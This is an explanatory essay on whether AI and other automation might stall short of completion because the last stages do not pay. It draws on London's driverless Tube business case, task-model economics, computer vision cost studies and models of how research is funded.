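# Could a transformative technology stall because its last stages do not pay?

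## What the argument claims and the economics it uses

A technology can work for most purposes and still lack its last stages: the final gains in reliability, the hardest engineering, service to the least profitable users, or the few kinds of work it cannot yet do. If the unfinished version already earns most of the money, perhaps nobody will pay to finish it, and it will stay as it is, temporarily or permanently. Most writing on this possibility is about automating human work, lately with artificial intelligence (AI), but the arithmetic is easier to follow in the case of a railway.

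### The driverless Tube

Railway engineers grade the automation of trains from 1 to 4. At grade 2 the train drives and stops itself, but a driver in the cab closes the doors and takes over when something goes wrong. At grade 3 the train has an attendant on board but no driver's cab, and at grade 4 it needs no staff. *What is GoA?*, by the transport blogger CLondoner92 (2026), lists eight London Underground lines at grade 2, including the Victoria, Central, Northern and Jubilee, and none at grade 4.

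In August 2020 Transport for London (TfL), the public body that runs the network, estimated the cost of the last step, converting the whole network to grade 4. Its business case leaked in October. According to Transport Network's *Driverless London Underground offers 'poor value for money'*, TfL expected to spend over £7bn on the conversion. Extra revenue and lower running costs would recover roughly a fifth of that, leaving TfL £5.6bn worse off. No line would cover its costs within the life of the equipment.

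Many of the tunnels are single bores with no escape walkway, and they lead to curved platforms of varying height. *Driverless Trains on London Underground* (Hawkins, 2020), a summary of the leaked document, explains that these conditions pointed to keeping an attendant on the train, which removes most of the saving on staff. The new safety equipment would also need upkeep, which would reduce the remaining saving (Batchelor, 2020, *Driverless Tube trains ‘would cost £7bn and still require onboard operator’*). The step to grade 2 looked far better in the same business case.

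TfL had a reason to produce a high cost estimate, since it was then fighting a government that wanted driverless trains as a condition of emergency funding. But the Department for Transport led the later study, with technical help from TfL. That study also put the cost at billions of pounds for each line, according to London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, in CiTTi Magazine, and the work went no further.

### The argument and its four versions

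Generalised, the reasoning runs like this:

1. The unfinished technology already earns most of what the finished one would earn.
2. The remaining steps cost more than the extra income they would bring.
3. Whoever could take those steps will do so only for a profit.
4. Neither the cost nor the reward will change enough to reverse the sum.

Therefore nobody takes the remaining steps, and the technology stays unfinished.

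The argument depends largely on counting only the extra value that the last step adds. Suppose a system earns £90m a year with people checking its work and would earn £100m without them. Finishing it is worth £10m a year, however impressive the finished system would be. Economists would call that £10m the incremental value of finishing, and it is the only figure that should be compared with the cost of the last step.

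No single author has put forward the whole argument. It comes in at least four versions, which concern different people making different decisions.

One version of the argument is about reliability. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) argue that good accuracy is often cheap but near-perfect accuracy is very expensive, so a firm does best to stop short of full automation and keep people for the cases the machine gets wrong. They expect this to be the long-run outcome for many tasks. Here the firm using AI decides where to stop, and a share of each task is left unautomated.

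A developer, by contrast, already sells a product to most of the market and has to decide whether years of further research would bring in enough new revenue to justify the expense. If not, the research stops before the capability exists anywhere.

A whole economy also has leftover tasks, which are too rare or too awkward to repay the cost of building a machine to do them. Each looks trivial, but people disagree about whether they are trivial taken together. Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang, in *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, published in The Gradient, think they are not, because AI would have to transform every essential sector and every step of the innovation process before it outdid the great inventions of the past.

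In the remaining version of the argument, the technology is complete and works, but reaching some customers costs more than they would pay. Li and colleagues use the cost of developing a system to help explain why early adoption of AI has been concentrated in large firms and standardised tasks, and why few small firms with complicated work have adopted it.

Evidence for one version of the argument often doesn't support another. The Tube is closer to the version about users, though it can look like a case of research that did not pay, because the know-how for driverless trains already exists. Paris converted its line 1 to driverless running in 2013, and Hawkins gives a reported payback period of 15 years. But that line has shallow tunnels and mostly straight platforms, and London lacks such tunnels.

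A technology that "stays unfinished" may have halted indefinitely, or it may be delayed and reach completion later than engineers could have delivered it. TfL's own document described a delay. It rated driverless conversion as reasonable value if combined with new trains and signalling, and it assumed corresponding dates, from 2028 for the Waterloo & City line to 2040 for the Central. The mayor's decision removed those dates. CLondoner92 mentions a more recent projection of about £21bn for three lines alone, without naming the document behind it; if the figure is right, waiting has made conversion more expensive. One year's evidence is not enough to tell a halt from a long delay. London Reconnections, a transport site, counted more than 100 metro systems built before 2000 and only four conversions to full automation by about 2021, which is compatible with either.

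Public bodies can still take an unprofitable last step, because they exist partly to pay for benefits that don't earn money. TfL found that passengers would gain in safety and in access to the trains, and that converting the Waterloo & City line would lose money but bring high non-financial benefits. However, Hawkins points out that TfL could install level boarding and platform doors without removing the driver. The social case for the last step is therefore smaller, because it can't include the benefits of those improvements.

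In practice, unprofitability is rarely the only obstacle. Ramani and Wang cite the well-paid Tube driver as an example of social and political barriers to technology, and the drivers' union vowed in 2014 to "go to war" over driverless trains, according to the BBC's *No driverless Tubes, London mayor says*. Judging by TfL's numbers, though, unprofitability alone would probably have been enough to stop driverless trains.

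### The task model and its cost rule

Economists use the task model to ask the same question about a whole economy. The model treats production as a long list of tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do. Li and colleagues trace the approach to 2003 work by David Autor and co-authors, which built on a 1998 paper by Joseph Zeira. Daron Acemoglu, Autor and Pascual Restrepo later developed the approach into the standard tool for studying automation.

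Its basic rule is short. Let a worker cost w an hour and finish a units of work in that time, and let a machine cost r an hour and finish b units. The firm uses the machine when

r / b < w / a,

that is, when the machine's cost per unit is below the worker's. Say a clerk costs £20 an hour and completes 10 reports, at £2 each. A machine that costs £45 an hour and completes 15 is faster than the clerk and still loses, because its reports cost £3 each. *Organizing Intelligence*, a recent theoretical paper, draws the general conclusion: the relative price decides, so people can keep their jobs even where AI is more productive at every task. (*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) goes on to add the costs of coordination inside firms.)

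But if the machine's rental falls to £24 an hour, its reports cost £1.60 each and the clerk loses the work. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) describes how more tasks shift from people to machines as AI improves or capital gets cheaper. The cost rule alone therefore gives a reason for delay. It implies a halt only if the machine's unit cost stops falling before it drops below the wage, or if nobody develops the machine in the first place.

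That second possibility involves a fixed cost, which someone pays once, however much the system is used. Suppose the report-writing machine needs £1m of development and saves 40p a report. It must then write 2.5 million reports to break even. A firm that needs 100,000 reports a year would wait 25 years to recover the money, so it sensibly decides not to build the machine. A supplier that sells the same machine to 100 such firms could recover the money in three months if it could charge them for the whole saving. In practice it will capture only part of the saving, and a competitor may copy the product and capture the rest.

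Scale therefore matters a great deal in this debate. Li and colleagues fitted their model to computer vision and found that individual firms would gain by automating tasks that account for about 11% of the pay for work the technology could affect. That share rose sharply when one supplier served the whole economy. The result weakens the version of the argument about leftover users and tasks, at least where the same task recurs in many places. It weakens the argument much less for a step like the Tube's, where TfL would have to pay again for every tunnel.

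### Complements, substitutes and Baumol's cost disease

Whether a few missing tasks matter depends on how well other things can replace them. Two tasks are substitutes if plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other, as more email makes up for fewer letters. They are complements if it does not. For example, a restaurant with twice the cooks but the same number of tables does not serve twice the dinners. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Tasks are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case production needs some of both. At σ = 0, the tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, like the ingredients of a recipe.

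People and machines can be substitutes within a task even though the tasks are complements. *AI and jobs* describes the usual set-up, in which a firm picks the cheaper method for each task but must complete every required task to produce one unit. Because the tasks are complements, those left unautomated can hold back everything else, an effect economists study in weak-link models. If tasks were easy substitutes, an economy could leave the last few to people with little effect.

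William Baumol described one consequence in the 1960s. Ramani and Wang illustrate it with an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings, where writing 100 times faster might only double the size of the economy. They don't show the calculation, but a simple example gives the same result. Suppose there are 100 workers, a think-piece and a unit of building each take one worker a day, and people want the two only in pairs. The economy makes 50 pairs a day. If AI makes writing 100 times faster, a pair takes 1.01 days of labour instead of 2, so the same workers make about 99 pairs a day. Output has nearly doubled, and about 99 of the workers are now in construction. Even if writing took no time at all, they could make only 100 pairs a day.

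The arithmetic depends on the assumption that people want the two goods in fixed proportion. If buildings and think-pieces were substitutes, people would buy fewer buildings and read more, and growth would be much faster. Ramani and Wang acknowledge that the exact numbers depend on how demand responds to prices and incomes.

Baumol's cost disease is the same effect seen in prices. Playing a Schubert string quartet takes four players as long as it did in Schubert's day. Their pay has to keep up with what they could earn in trades where productivity has risen, so a concert becomes more expensive relative to a television, even though the players are no less efficient than before. Activities that improve slowly therefore take a growing share of spending, as long as people keep wanting them. In the economic history that Ramani and Wang draw on, productivity has risen slowly in healthcare and education,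 as in the quartet, and faster in manufacturing and farming, as in making televisions.

Applied to AI, the cost disease can reduce the share of income that goes to the owners of the machines. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), a growth model in which machines learn from data, distinguishes two effects. When machines get better at tasks they already do, and tasks are complements, the output of those tasks becomes so cheap that capital's share of income falls. When machines take over new tasks, the share rises. In the model, the second effect is stronger. But if machines stopped taking over new tasks and kept improving at their existing ones, only the cost disease would remain, and capital's share would sink towards zero as spending moved to the work that people still did. In an economy stuck just short of full automation, that work would therefore have become very expensive, giving somebody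 a growing reason to automate it. This is where premise 4, that the sum never reverses, is hardest to defend.

### Does unprofitable development count as development ceasing?

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposes the Technological Completion Conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological efforts "do not effectively cease", humanity will in the long run obtain all the "important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". On this view, funding decisions affect when and in what order humanity obtains these capabilities, but not which ones it obtains, because general progress in instruments and understanding eventually makes a neglected route so easy that "even a tiny effort will succeed".

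Bostrom compares research to sand poured into a large box. Where one pours determines where the piles build up first, but anyone who keeps pouring will fill the box.

Bostrom's conjecture conflicts with the argument about last stages much less than it first appears to. The conjecture is about capabilities, and Bostrom says that having a capability does not mean anyone will use it. If Paris runs driverless trains and London does not, the world still has the capability. The same is true when some customers are too costly to serve, or when people keep doing a task because they do it more cheaply than an existing machine. The conjecture also covers only important and basic capabilities, which may exclude many last stages, though hardly a machine able to do all human work. Nor does it set a date. When Bostrom discusses whether progress might level off, he asks the sceptic to consider 10,000 years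 as well as 50, so a delay of a century would be compatible with the conjecture.

The version of the argument about research still conflicts with the conjecture. Suppose no one ever develops a possible and important capability because it would never pay. The conjecture makes an exception if development ceases, but that does not seem to have happened here. The exception concerns scientific and technological effort as a whole, and firms that turn away from one unprofitable step keep spending elsewhere. This would be a counterexample of the kind Bostrom himself describes, in which research continues but an important capability that could be developed never is. Effort would cease only if the remaining steps failed to pay in every field at once and nobody funded research for other reasons. That would not refute the conjecture, but we could not infer from it whether the technology gets finished.

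The disagreement is about whether knowledge gained in other fields lowers the cost of research that doesn't yet pay. Funders put money where they expect a return, so they will support that research only if its cost falls enough. Bostrom's case that it will is plausible over long periods, since better instruments and cheaper computing help nearly every field. His case is weaker for a step whose cost consists of digging, testing or collecting data that no other project needs. He also allows that some problems might not divide into separately feasible steps, as with a very complex system that tolerates no errors and that engineers cannot test in parts. A last stage of that kind could stay expensive even as related work got cheaper.

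In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that machines more intelligent than people would design still more intelligent ones, but only "absent defeaters". Some defeaters are situational, such as disasters and shortages of resources. Others are motivational, meaning that people could build the machines but are disinclined to, or actively prevent one another from building them. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely to stop the process.

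His examples involve reluctance and prohibition more than price, but unprofitability also fits the category. Bostrom objects that a decision to give up technological development would have to be worldwide and permanent, which is difficult to arrange and harder to enforce. Unprofitability needs neither agreement nor enforcement, because each firm reaches the same conclusion from its own accounts. But like a ban, it can be ended by one exception. If others can copy the capability, a single government, university or rich enthusiast willing to lose money would be enough. The number of possible exceptions depends on the cost. Thousands of institutions could fund a £1m research project, but very few could afford to lose £7bn.

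## When the last gains in reliability cost more than they save

Economists have worked out the reliability version of the argument in more detail than the others. In this version, a firm stops improving a machine once preventing more errors would cost more than paying people to catch and correct them.

### A worked example

Suppose that halving a system's errors takes ten times the spending. A system that gets 10% of cases wrong costs $10,000, one that gets 5% wrong costs $100,000, and the next two halvings bring the cost to $1m and then $10m. Suppose also that each percentage point of error removed saves a firm $10,000 a year for five years, or $50,000 in all, ignoring interest.

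| Improvement | Extra cost | Extra saving for one firm | Extra saving for 100 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 5% errors | $90,000 | $250,000 | $25m |
| 5% to 2.5% | $900,000 | $125,000 | $12.5m |
| 2.5% to 1.25% | $9m | $62,500 | $6.25m |

One firm buys the first improvement and stops at 5%, because the next would cost $900,000 and save $125,000. A hundred firms that share a system have the same development costs but save a hundred times as much, so they go on to 2.5%. They stop there because the next improvement would cost another $9m and save only $6.25m.

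A hundredfold increase in users therefore pays for one more halving. Each halving in this example costs ten times as much as the one before and saves half as much, so it needs twenty times as many users to pay for itself. More users make further halvings worthwhile, but there is still a point where the next one costs more than it saves. The step to 1.25% takes 144 firms, and the step to 0.625% takes 2,880.

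However, the stopping point matters only if it comes before the machine is good enough to work alone, and few jobs demand perfection. The hundred firms' shared system is already more accurate than workers who get 3% of cases wrong, but if workers get only 1% wrong, the firms stop improving the system too early and still need them. Whether full automation pays therefore depends on how fast the cost of improving reliability rises and how accurate people are.

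### From accuracy to hours of work

Li and colleagues tried to measure both. They chose computer vision, in which software classifies images, because researchers understand its costs better than those of most other kinds of AI.

Their cost curve comes from an experiment. They took an image-recognition model that had already learned 500 categories of picture and trained it further on new ones, a process called fine-tuning. They varied the number of categories it had to tell apart (from 2 to 500), the number of example images, the size of the model and the length of training, which gave them 80 set-ups and 4,000 observations. Then they fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts how a model's performance improves as its developers put more into it:

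H = K × (A/D^a + B/T^b + C/M^c + G)

H is the loss, a measure of how much uncertainty the model leaves about the right answer. D is the amount of data, T the number of training steps and M the size of the model, and the remaining letters are constants estimated from the experiment. Each of the first three terms shrinks as developers spend more, but more and more slowly. With two categories, for example, b is 0.40, so doubling the number of training steps removes only about a quarter of the second term.

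The returns diminish quickly. On a two-category task, a small set-up saves 80% of the labour that a flawless model would save, and a medium one saves 91%. The medium set-up uses a model 20 times larger and five times as many training steps, so training costs about 100 times as much.

The curve is a poorer guide to the last few errors. The estimate of G is slightly negative (−0.30, with a standard error of 0.17), which, taken literally, implies that some large but finite outlay would remove all uncertainty. Li and colleagues warn against using the formula far outside the range they tested, and near-perfect accuracy may well lie outside it. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that the cost rises steeply than it is for any particular cost of the final step.

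To turn accuracy into hours of work, the model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For categories with probabilities p, entropy is −Σ p log p. With logarithms to base 2, it is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions that someone must settle to reach an answer: eight equally likely categories have an entropy of 3, because three questions are enough to pick one out. The share of labour that the AI saves is then

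r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req),

where H_task is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the image, H_AI is what remains after the AI has looked, and H_req is what remains after a competent worker has. If those are 3, 0.9 and 0.2, the AI has done 2.1 of the 2.8 units of work and saves 75% of the labour. When the AI matches the worker, r reaches 1 and the visual part of the task needs no people. Full automation in this model therefore means making no more mistakes than an ordinary employee, which is a much lower bar than perfection.

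The evidence for measuring work this way comes partly from psychology experiments of the early 1950s, in which people's reaction times rose linearly with the entropy of the choice they faced. Applying that result to a radiologist's working day is a large extrapolation. The formula also assumes that a person can pick up exactly where the machine left off. In a field experiment that Li and colleagues cite, radiologists who received an AI's predictions did not always make more accurate diagnoses. If checking a machine's answer often means redoing the work, partial automation saves less than the formula implies.

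Finally, the firm chooses the accuracy that minimises its total cost, which is wages for the remaining labour plus the cost of building and running the AI. Each unit of uncertainty removed saves the same amount of labour until the AI matches the worker, after which further accuracy saves nothing. Each unit also costs more to remove than the last. If each improvement up to the worker's standard costs less than it saves, the firm automates fully. If improvements start to cost more than they save before that point, it automates partially. If the total saving would not cover the fixed costs, it leaves the task to people.

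### The fixed cost does most of the work

To apply the model, Li and colleagues used 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what workers do. They asked 3,778 people who knew the jobs how often workers typically get each task wrong and how often someone guessing blindly would. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, estimated how many separate decisions and categories each task involves and how much of it depends on sight, and five researchers checked its answers. Data on pay, employment and firm size came from official statistics.

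If every firm has to build its own systems, roughly 11% of pay for this visual work is worth automating, with 8.4 points from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation. If a single system serves everyone in the country who does a given task, the total rises to 99.6%, of which 95.8 points are full automation. Sharing systems only within an industry group still brings the total to 96.7%.

These figures fit poorly with the paper's conclusion that partial automation is often the long-run outcome for firms. Partial automation is more common than full automation only when each firm builds its own system, and in that case 89% of the visual work is not automated. When users across the economy share the cost, partial automation falls to about 4% of the total. When an industry group chooses partial automation, the AI still does 93% of the visual work on average. The rising price of accuracy stops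 the hundred firms in the worked example, but in these estimates it rarely stops anyone who has enough users, and the main obstacle is the fixed cost of building a system.

That fixed cost is about $3.5m per system over five years, nearly all of it for engineers and other specialists. The figure comes from a single IBM project, which involved forecasting rather than vision, and is adjusted for pay growth since 2018. Li and colleagues apply it to every task, from inspecting luggage to counting animals. The firm-level result of 11% depends heavily on this figure, and one project is weak evidence for it.

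The cost of accuracy still matters for complicated tasks. Airport security screeners mostly sort what they see into a few categories, and if an industry group shares its systems, AI can take over about 24% of their working time, nearly all of it through full automation. Zoologists, who may have to tell some 250 species apart, spend 13% of their time on visual tasks, and AI takes over less than half of that, always through partial automation. The pattern in the worked example therefore occurs in real occupations, but in computer vision such occupations seem to be a minority.

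These results cover only computer vision, which would replace work worth less than 4% of US pay even if one system per task served the whole country. They don't show how much of the remaining work other kinds of AI could profitably do, although Li and colleagues expect the same reasoning to apply to language models.

### How long people stay cheaper

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, assumed that a firm either builds a system as accurate as its workers or leaves the task to them. It found that the visual tasks worth automating accounted for 23% of the pay for all visual tasks if each firm built its own system, and 88% if one system served the whole economy.

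The drop from 23% to 11% between the two studies comes from changed assumptions and doesn't mean that automation became less attractive. The later study assumes, for example, that firms retrain their systems six times a year instead of once, and it counts only the part of each task that depends on sight. Since these changes halved the result, both figures are best read as rough estimates.

Svanberg and colleagues illustrate the problem of fixed costs with a small bakery. Its five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients, so a camera that did the checking would save about $14,000 a year. A full computer vision project costs $1.77m in engineering at the start and $243,000 a year to maintain. On those figures, the bakery would need more than 200 bakers to recover the cost of the engineers alone.

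The study also tried a "bare-bones" version, in which data and computing are free and the only expense is a small team to set up the system, at $165,000 plus $123,000 a year. The bakery would still need more than 50 bakers for the system to pay for itself. Across the economy, the share of visual work worth automating at firm level rose only to 49%. About half of this work would therefore stay with people even if a model reached the required accuracy at no cost, if each firm had to pay its own engineers to install it.

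Costs will fall, though. The study's simulation starts in 2022 and assumes that each firm builds its own system. If costs fall 50% a year, machines become cheaper than people for half of the visual work by 2026, but people are still cheaper for some tasks in 2042. If costs fall 10% a year, machines are cheaper for less than half of the work in 2042.

Progress is so slow because the remaining tasks differ greatly in how much spending they can justify. In a few, one firm has enough well-paid people doing the work to justify a $100m system, while others would not repay $1,000. Each equal step in automation therefore requires costs to fall by another multiple. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary of the research by some of its authors, adds that even a firm with more than a million workers could not justify automating the last 15% of its visual tasks.

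If costs keep falling steadily, these simulations show a delay rather than a halt. In the worked example, the lone firm stuck at 5% errors needs the price of the next improvement to fall by a factor of about seven. That takes around three years if prices fall by half each year, and nearly 19 years if they fall by 10%. Partial automation is a long-run outcome only if costs stop falling before the next improvement pays for itself. The calculation by Li and colleagues can't establish that they will, because it uses prices from a single moment.

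Still, there is some reason to expect costs to fall slowly. Computing was getting about 22% cheaper each year when the researchers made their estimates, but data and engineering costs had no such steady trend. As computing gets cheaper, it also makes up less of the total cost, so the total depends more on the costs that change slowly. Li and colleagues raised their figure for engineering by about a fifth because technical salaries grew between 2018 and 2024. Engineering, the largest cost in their firm-level estimates, was therefore rising, and it will keep rising unless AI itself makes development cheaper.

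Sharing systems would bring most of the benefit without waiting for prices to fall, but Brookings notes that the 88% estimate leaves out the costs of sales and administration. Sellers would have to persuade thousands of firms to buy, and Svanberg and colleagues cite an estimate that sellers of business software may close as few as 20% of their deals. A system that reads X-rays for broken bones may also fail to recognise cancer on an ultrasound, although the catalogue counts both as the same task. In simulations by Svanberg and colleagues, substantial automation came within a decade when shared systems grew by 20% a year, but took several decades when they grew by 5%.

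### When the human check disappears

In both the worked example and the model, savings grow gradually as errors are removed. In practice, a large part of the saving may come all at once, when the system becomes reliable enough to run unsupervised. A car that needs a driver ready to take over saves nothing on drivers' wages, even if the driver rarely touches the wheel. Similarly, keeping an attendant on board Tube trains removed most of the saving on staff.

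In the worked example, suppose each firm can stop paying someone to check the system's output once errors fall to 1.25%. Counting only corrected errors, the benefit of reaching that rate fell $2.75m short of the cost across the hundred firms. Over five years, that shortfall is $5,500 per firm per year, so the step pays if each checker costs more than that, as almost any would, even part-time. Finishing is therefore worth much more than the earlier calculation showed.

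The jump in savings does little for a firm on its own. Going from 5% to 1.25% would cost it an extra $9.9m and save $187,500 in corrections, so it would have to save about $1.9m a year on checking to break even. For computer vision, Svanberg and colleagues similarly estimated that doubling the value of an AI system relative to the worker it replaced would raise the share of work worth automating at firm level only from 23% to 30%. A jump in savings therefore helps most where many users share the cost, which is where the obstacle was already lowest.

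Jumps in savings can also weaken the case for partial automation. The bakery's camera would free up about a third of one baker's time, but a bakery can't easily employ four and two-thirds bakers. Unless the owner finds other work for the spare hours, the camera saves nothing until the freed time adds up to a whole baker's job. Firms therefore have less reason to stop partway, and will tend either to leave the task alone or to keep automating until they can do without the worker.

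Still, a firm gets the jump in savings only if it can remove the human check. A regulator, an insurer or a nervous customer may insist on a human signature long after the system's error rate has fallen below the human one. The firm would then be paying for accuracy that saves no more labour, and it would be right to stop early.

### Accuracy that someone else has paid for

In the models above, each user or group of users pays for accuracy one task at a time. The developer of a general-purpose AI model instead improves performance on thousands of tasks and spreads the cost over all of them. A firm that could never have justified the cost of cutting errors from 5% to 2.5% may get that improvement in the next release for the price of a subscription.

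The vision studies already allow for some of this, since both assume that the firm starts with a general model and pays only to adapt it. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that general models would make adaptation unnecessary. They gave the example of a manufacturer that wants to identify its own spare parts from customers' photographs, because no developer of a general model is likely to have enough pictures of those parts. They also expected progress in general models to slow as further gains became more expensive.

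Language models kept improving at text-based tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 judgements from experienced workers on how well the models handled over 6,000 such tasks. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The improvement was broad across tasks, with little sign of sudden leaps in a few. This pattern would be expected if accuracy on any given task is mostly a by-product of spending on the general model, in which case models can get better at a task even when nobody would have paid for that improvement.

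If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030. Firms would get this accuracy without paying for it task by task, but 3% to 12% of attempts would still fall short of "minimally sufficient quality". A firm that needs better results would still have to check the work or pay for further improvement itself. General models therefore do much to get firms past the cheap and middle parts of the cost curve. The forecast gives less reason to expect them to finish the last part by 2030, though nothing in it suggests that progress would end then.

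They also leave in place the cost of fitting the model to a particular business, which was the main obstacle in the bare-bones calculation. Some text-based work needs very little fitting, since an employee can paste a document into a chat window. Svanberg and colleagues accept that language carries over between settings much better than vision does, and that firms often already hold plenty of text. An estimate of $3.5m in fixed costs is surely far too high for that kind of work, though it could be closer to the truth for a system that must act within a company's own records and procedures.

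### What usage data leave out

Data from the AI company Anthropic seem to show that businesses use AI more for costly tasks than for cheap ones, though one might expect the reverse if cost were holding automation back. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) analysed a million records from August 2025 of businesses using the company's Claude models through an interface that charges by the amount of text processed. Tasks typical of computing and mathematical jobs cost over 50% more than sales tasks, yet they made up 44% of the traffic.

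Much of that pattern arises because expensive tasks, such as writing software, are often valuable and well suited to the models. When Appel and colleagues compared tasks with similar characteristics, the relationship reversed, and a task that cost 1% more was used about 0.29% less. By that estimate, cutting the price of a task by 10% would raise its use by only about 3%. They describe this part of the analysis as preliminary, and it compares different tasks at one time instead of tracking how customers responded to a price change. Still, it suggests that running costs rarely determine how much businesses use the model once they have adopted it.

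But the main concern in the vision studies was the cost of the engineers who build a system, next to which the computing needed to run it costs little. The price that Appel and colleagues measured covers only the text that goes into and out of the model. It leaves out connecting the model to a firm's systems, preparing the firm's data and paying people to check the results, so firms could be insensitive to that price and still find the whole project too expensive.

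The more serious difficulty is that usage records contain only tasks that somebody attempted. Suppose each use of AI costs $5 on a task worth $50, $5 on a task worth $4, and $1 on a task worth $2. Firms will use AI for the first and third tasks. If the records show that the expensive task is much more popular than the cheap one, an analyst might conclude that cost doesn't matter. But the records would omit the second task, which cost ruled out. Statistical controls cannot fix this, because they work only on tasks in the sample.

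The least-used 80% of task categories account for only about a tenth of business use. Some are uncommon kinds of work. For others, Appel and colleagues suggest that a single barrier may be enough to prevent adoption: the model can't reason well enough, the firm can't supply the necessary data, or a regulator hasn't given approval.

Their data give some evidence about the second of these barriers. Businesses give the model much longer inputs when they want longer, more complex outputs, and each 1% increase in input length is associated with only a 0.38% increase in output length. Writing code suits the model partly because the relevant information is already in one place. Planning how to win over an important client may depend on things that a few sales staff know and have never written down. Gathering such information is a fixed cost that a supplier can't spread across customers, because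 each customer's information is different. The hundred firms in the worked example could share a system, but each would have to pay to gather its own information.

To find out how often cost stops a task from being automated, researchers would need to see the projects that firms priced and then rejected. If they can't, they could look for tasks that firms start to automate only after a large price cut.

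## Who pays for the final research when a partial version already sells

Firms can evaluate an AI system only after a developer has done the research behind it. Whether the developer finishes that research depends partly on how much it already earns from a partial version.

### The rule for going on

Suppose a company has spent $9bn developing a product and has a partial version that will earn $7bn without more research. Trying to finish the product would cost another $2bn and have a 50% chance of success. The finished version would earn $10bn instead of $7bn. If the attempt fails, the company can still sell the partial version.

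The company gets $7bn if it stops. If it continues, it spends $2bn on research and has an even chance of getting $10bn or $7bn. That averages $8.5bn, or $6.5bn after the research cost, so the company does better to stop.

The same comparison gives a general rule. Let V be the value of the finished product, U the value of the unfinished one, p the chance of success and C the remaining cost. Going on is worth pV + (1 − p)U − C, and stopping is worth U. Going on is therefore better when

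p × (V − U) > C,

that is, when the chance of success times the incremental value of finishing exceeds the remaining cost. In the example, the left-hand side is half of $3bn, or $1.5bn, which is less than $2bn. If the company had no partial version to sell, U would be zero, the expected gain would be $5bn, and it would go on. The research is equally difficult in both cases and the finished product is equally good.

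The decision is fairly close. The company would also continue the research if the partial version were worth less than $6bn, or if the chance of success were above two-thirds, so a modest error in its estimates could lead it to the wrong choice.

The rule leaves out the $9bn because the company can't get it back whatever it does. Its managers may feel that stopping would waste the money, but they have already spent it on something worth $7bn, and trying to finish would, on average, add $500m to the loss. If there were no partial version to sell, counting the $9bn could lead them to the opposite mistake, stopping when they should continue. Continuing would be right in that case, even though nobody should have started an $11bn project for an even chance of $10bn.

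### Paying for one stage at a time

Research can usually be done in stages, so the company rarely has to commit the whole remaining $2bn at once. Suppose it can first spend $400m on a trial that shows for certain whether the last step will work, and then complete that step for $1.6bn. If the trial shows that the step won't work, the company stops and loses only $400m. If the trial shows that it will, the company spends the $1.6bn to gain $3bn. On average it comes out $300m ahead, although the total cost, the chance of success and the reward are the same as before. The trial is worth running as long as it accounts for less than $1bn of the $2bn.

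The economists Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, worked out a general version. In their model the owner pays for a project as it goes along, receives nothing until the end and can abandon it at any point. Each stage reveals a little more about the final benefit, so the owner's estimate moves up or down and becomes more certain. Let μ be the expected benefit, σ its standard deviation (a measure of the uncertainty) and C the expected remaining cost. The owner should go on when

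C < E[Y | Y > μ],

where Y is a normally distributed quantity with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the right-hand side is the average of its values above μ. That average is always higher than μ, so a project can deserve funding even when its expected benefit is below its remaining cost. When the benefit is almost certain, the difference disappears and the simple comparison returns.

The benefit in this model can be measured net of an existing substitute, so the model can account for the partial version. In the example, the expected benefit of finishing and its standard deviation are both $1.5bn. The formula gives a cutoff of about $1.1bn, so the company should continue. A normal distribution only roughly approximates a bet with two outcomes, and the result assumes that the company learns steadily as it spends. Still, the company should probably accept the staged bet, even though it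 was right to turn down the single one.

For very uncertain research, this is a serious weakness in the argument about last stages. But Roberts and Weitzman point out that funding a project can be sensible even if it will probably never be completed, because the early stages might bring unexpectedly good news. If the uncertainty is more than about 1.25 times the remaining cost, the owner should continue even when the expected benefit is negative. Owners will eventually abandon most such projects. The model therefore explains why companies keep attempting last stages better than why they would complete them.

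Developers also have good reason to run cheap, informative tests first, as aircraft makers do with small models in wind tunnels. The remaining work is then expensive but fairly predictable, and the cutoff rises towards the full remaining cost. The driverless Tube was at that point, since most of what remained was construction. Research towards AI that can do all human work is much less predictable, so the freedom to stop partway is worth more. Progress could also come in sudden breakthroughs, which this model leaves out.

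Roberts and Weitzman also consider projects that can pay off at any stage, such as a product that a firm could either launch now or test further. More research then only supplies information, so it is worth doing only while the firm is unsure whether to launch. If the product looks clearly profitable, the firm should stop testing and sell it. In their model, though, launching ends the project. An AI company can sell one model while it trains the next, so early sales don't force it to stop the research.

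### Why a newcomer may finish what the incumbent won't

The owner of a partial version gains less from finishing it than a newcomer would, because the new profits partly replace the owner's existing ones. Economists call this the replacement effect and usually trace it to Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Arrow compared a monopolist that improves its own production with an outside inventor who licenses the same improvement to a competitive industry.

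Suppose buyers would take 100 units of a product if it were free, and one fewer for every $1 on the price. A monopolist whose costs are $60 a unit earns the most by selling 20 units at $80, for a profit of $400. If an invention cuts the cost to $50, the monopolist sells 25 units at $75 and makes $625, so the invention is worth $225 to the monopolist. In a competitive industry, the price before the invention would be $60 and buyers would take 40 units. An inventor could charge the producers a royalty of $10 a unit and collect $400.

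A monopolist gains less from an invention than an outside inventor would, but the gap is proportionally smaller for larger inventions. If production became free, the monopolist would gain $2,100 and the outside inventor would collect $2,500. Many last stages are small improvements, where the monopolist's disadvantage is proportionally greatest.

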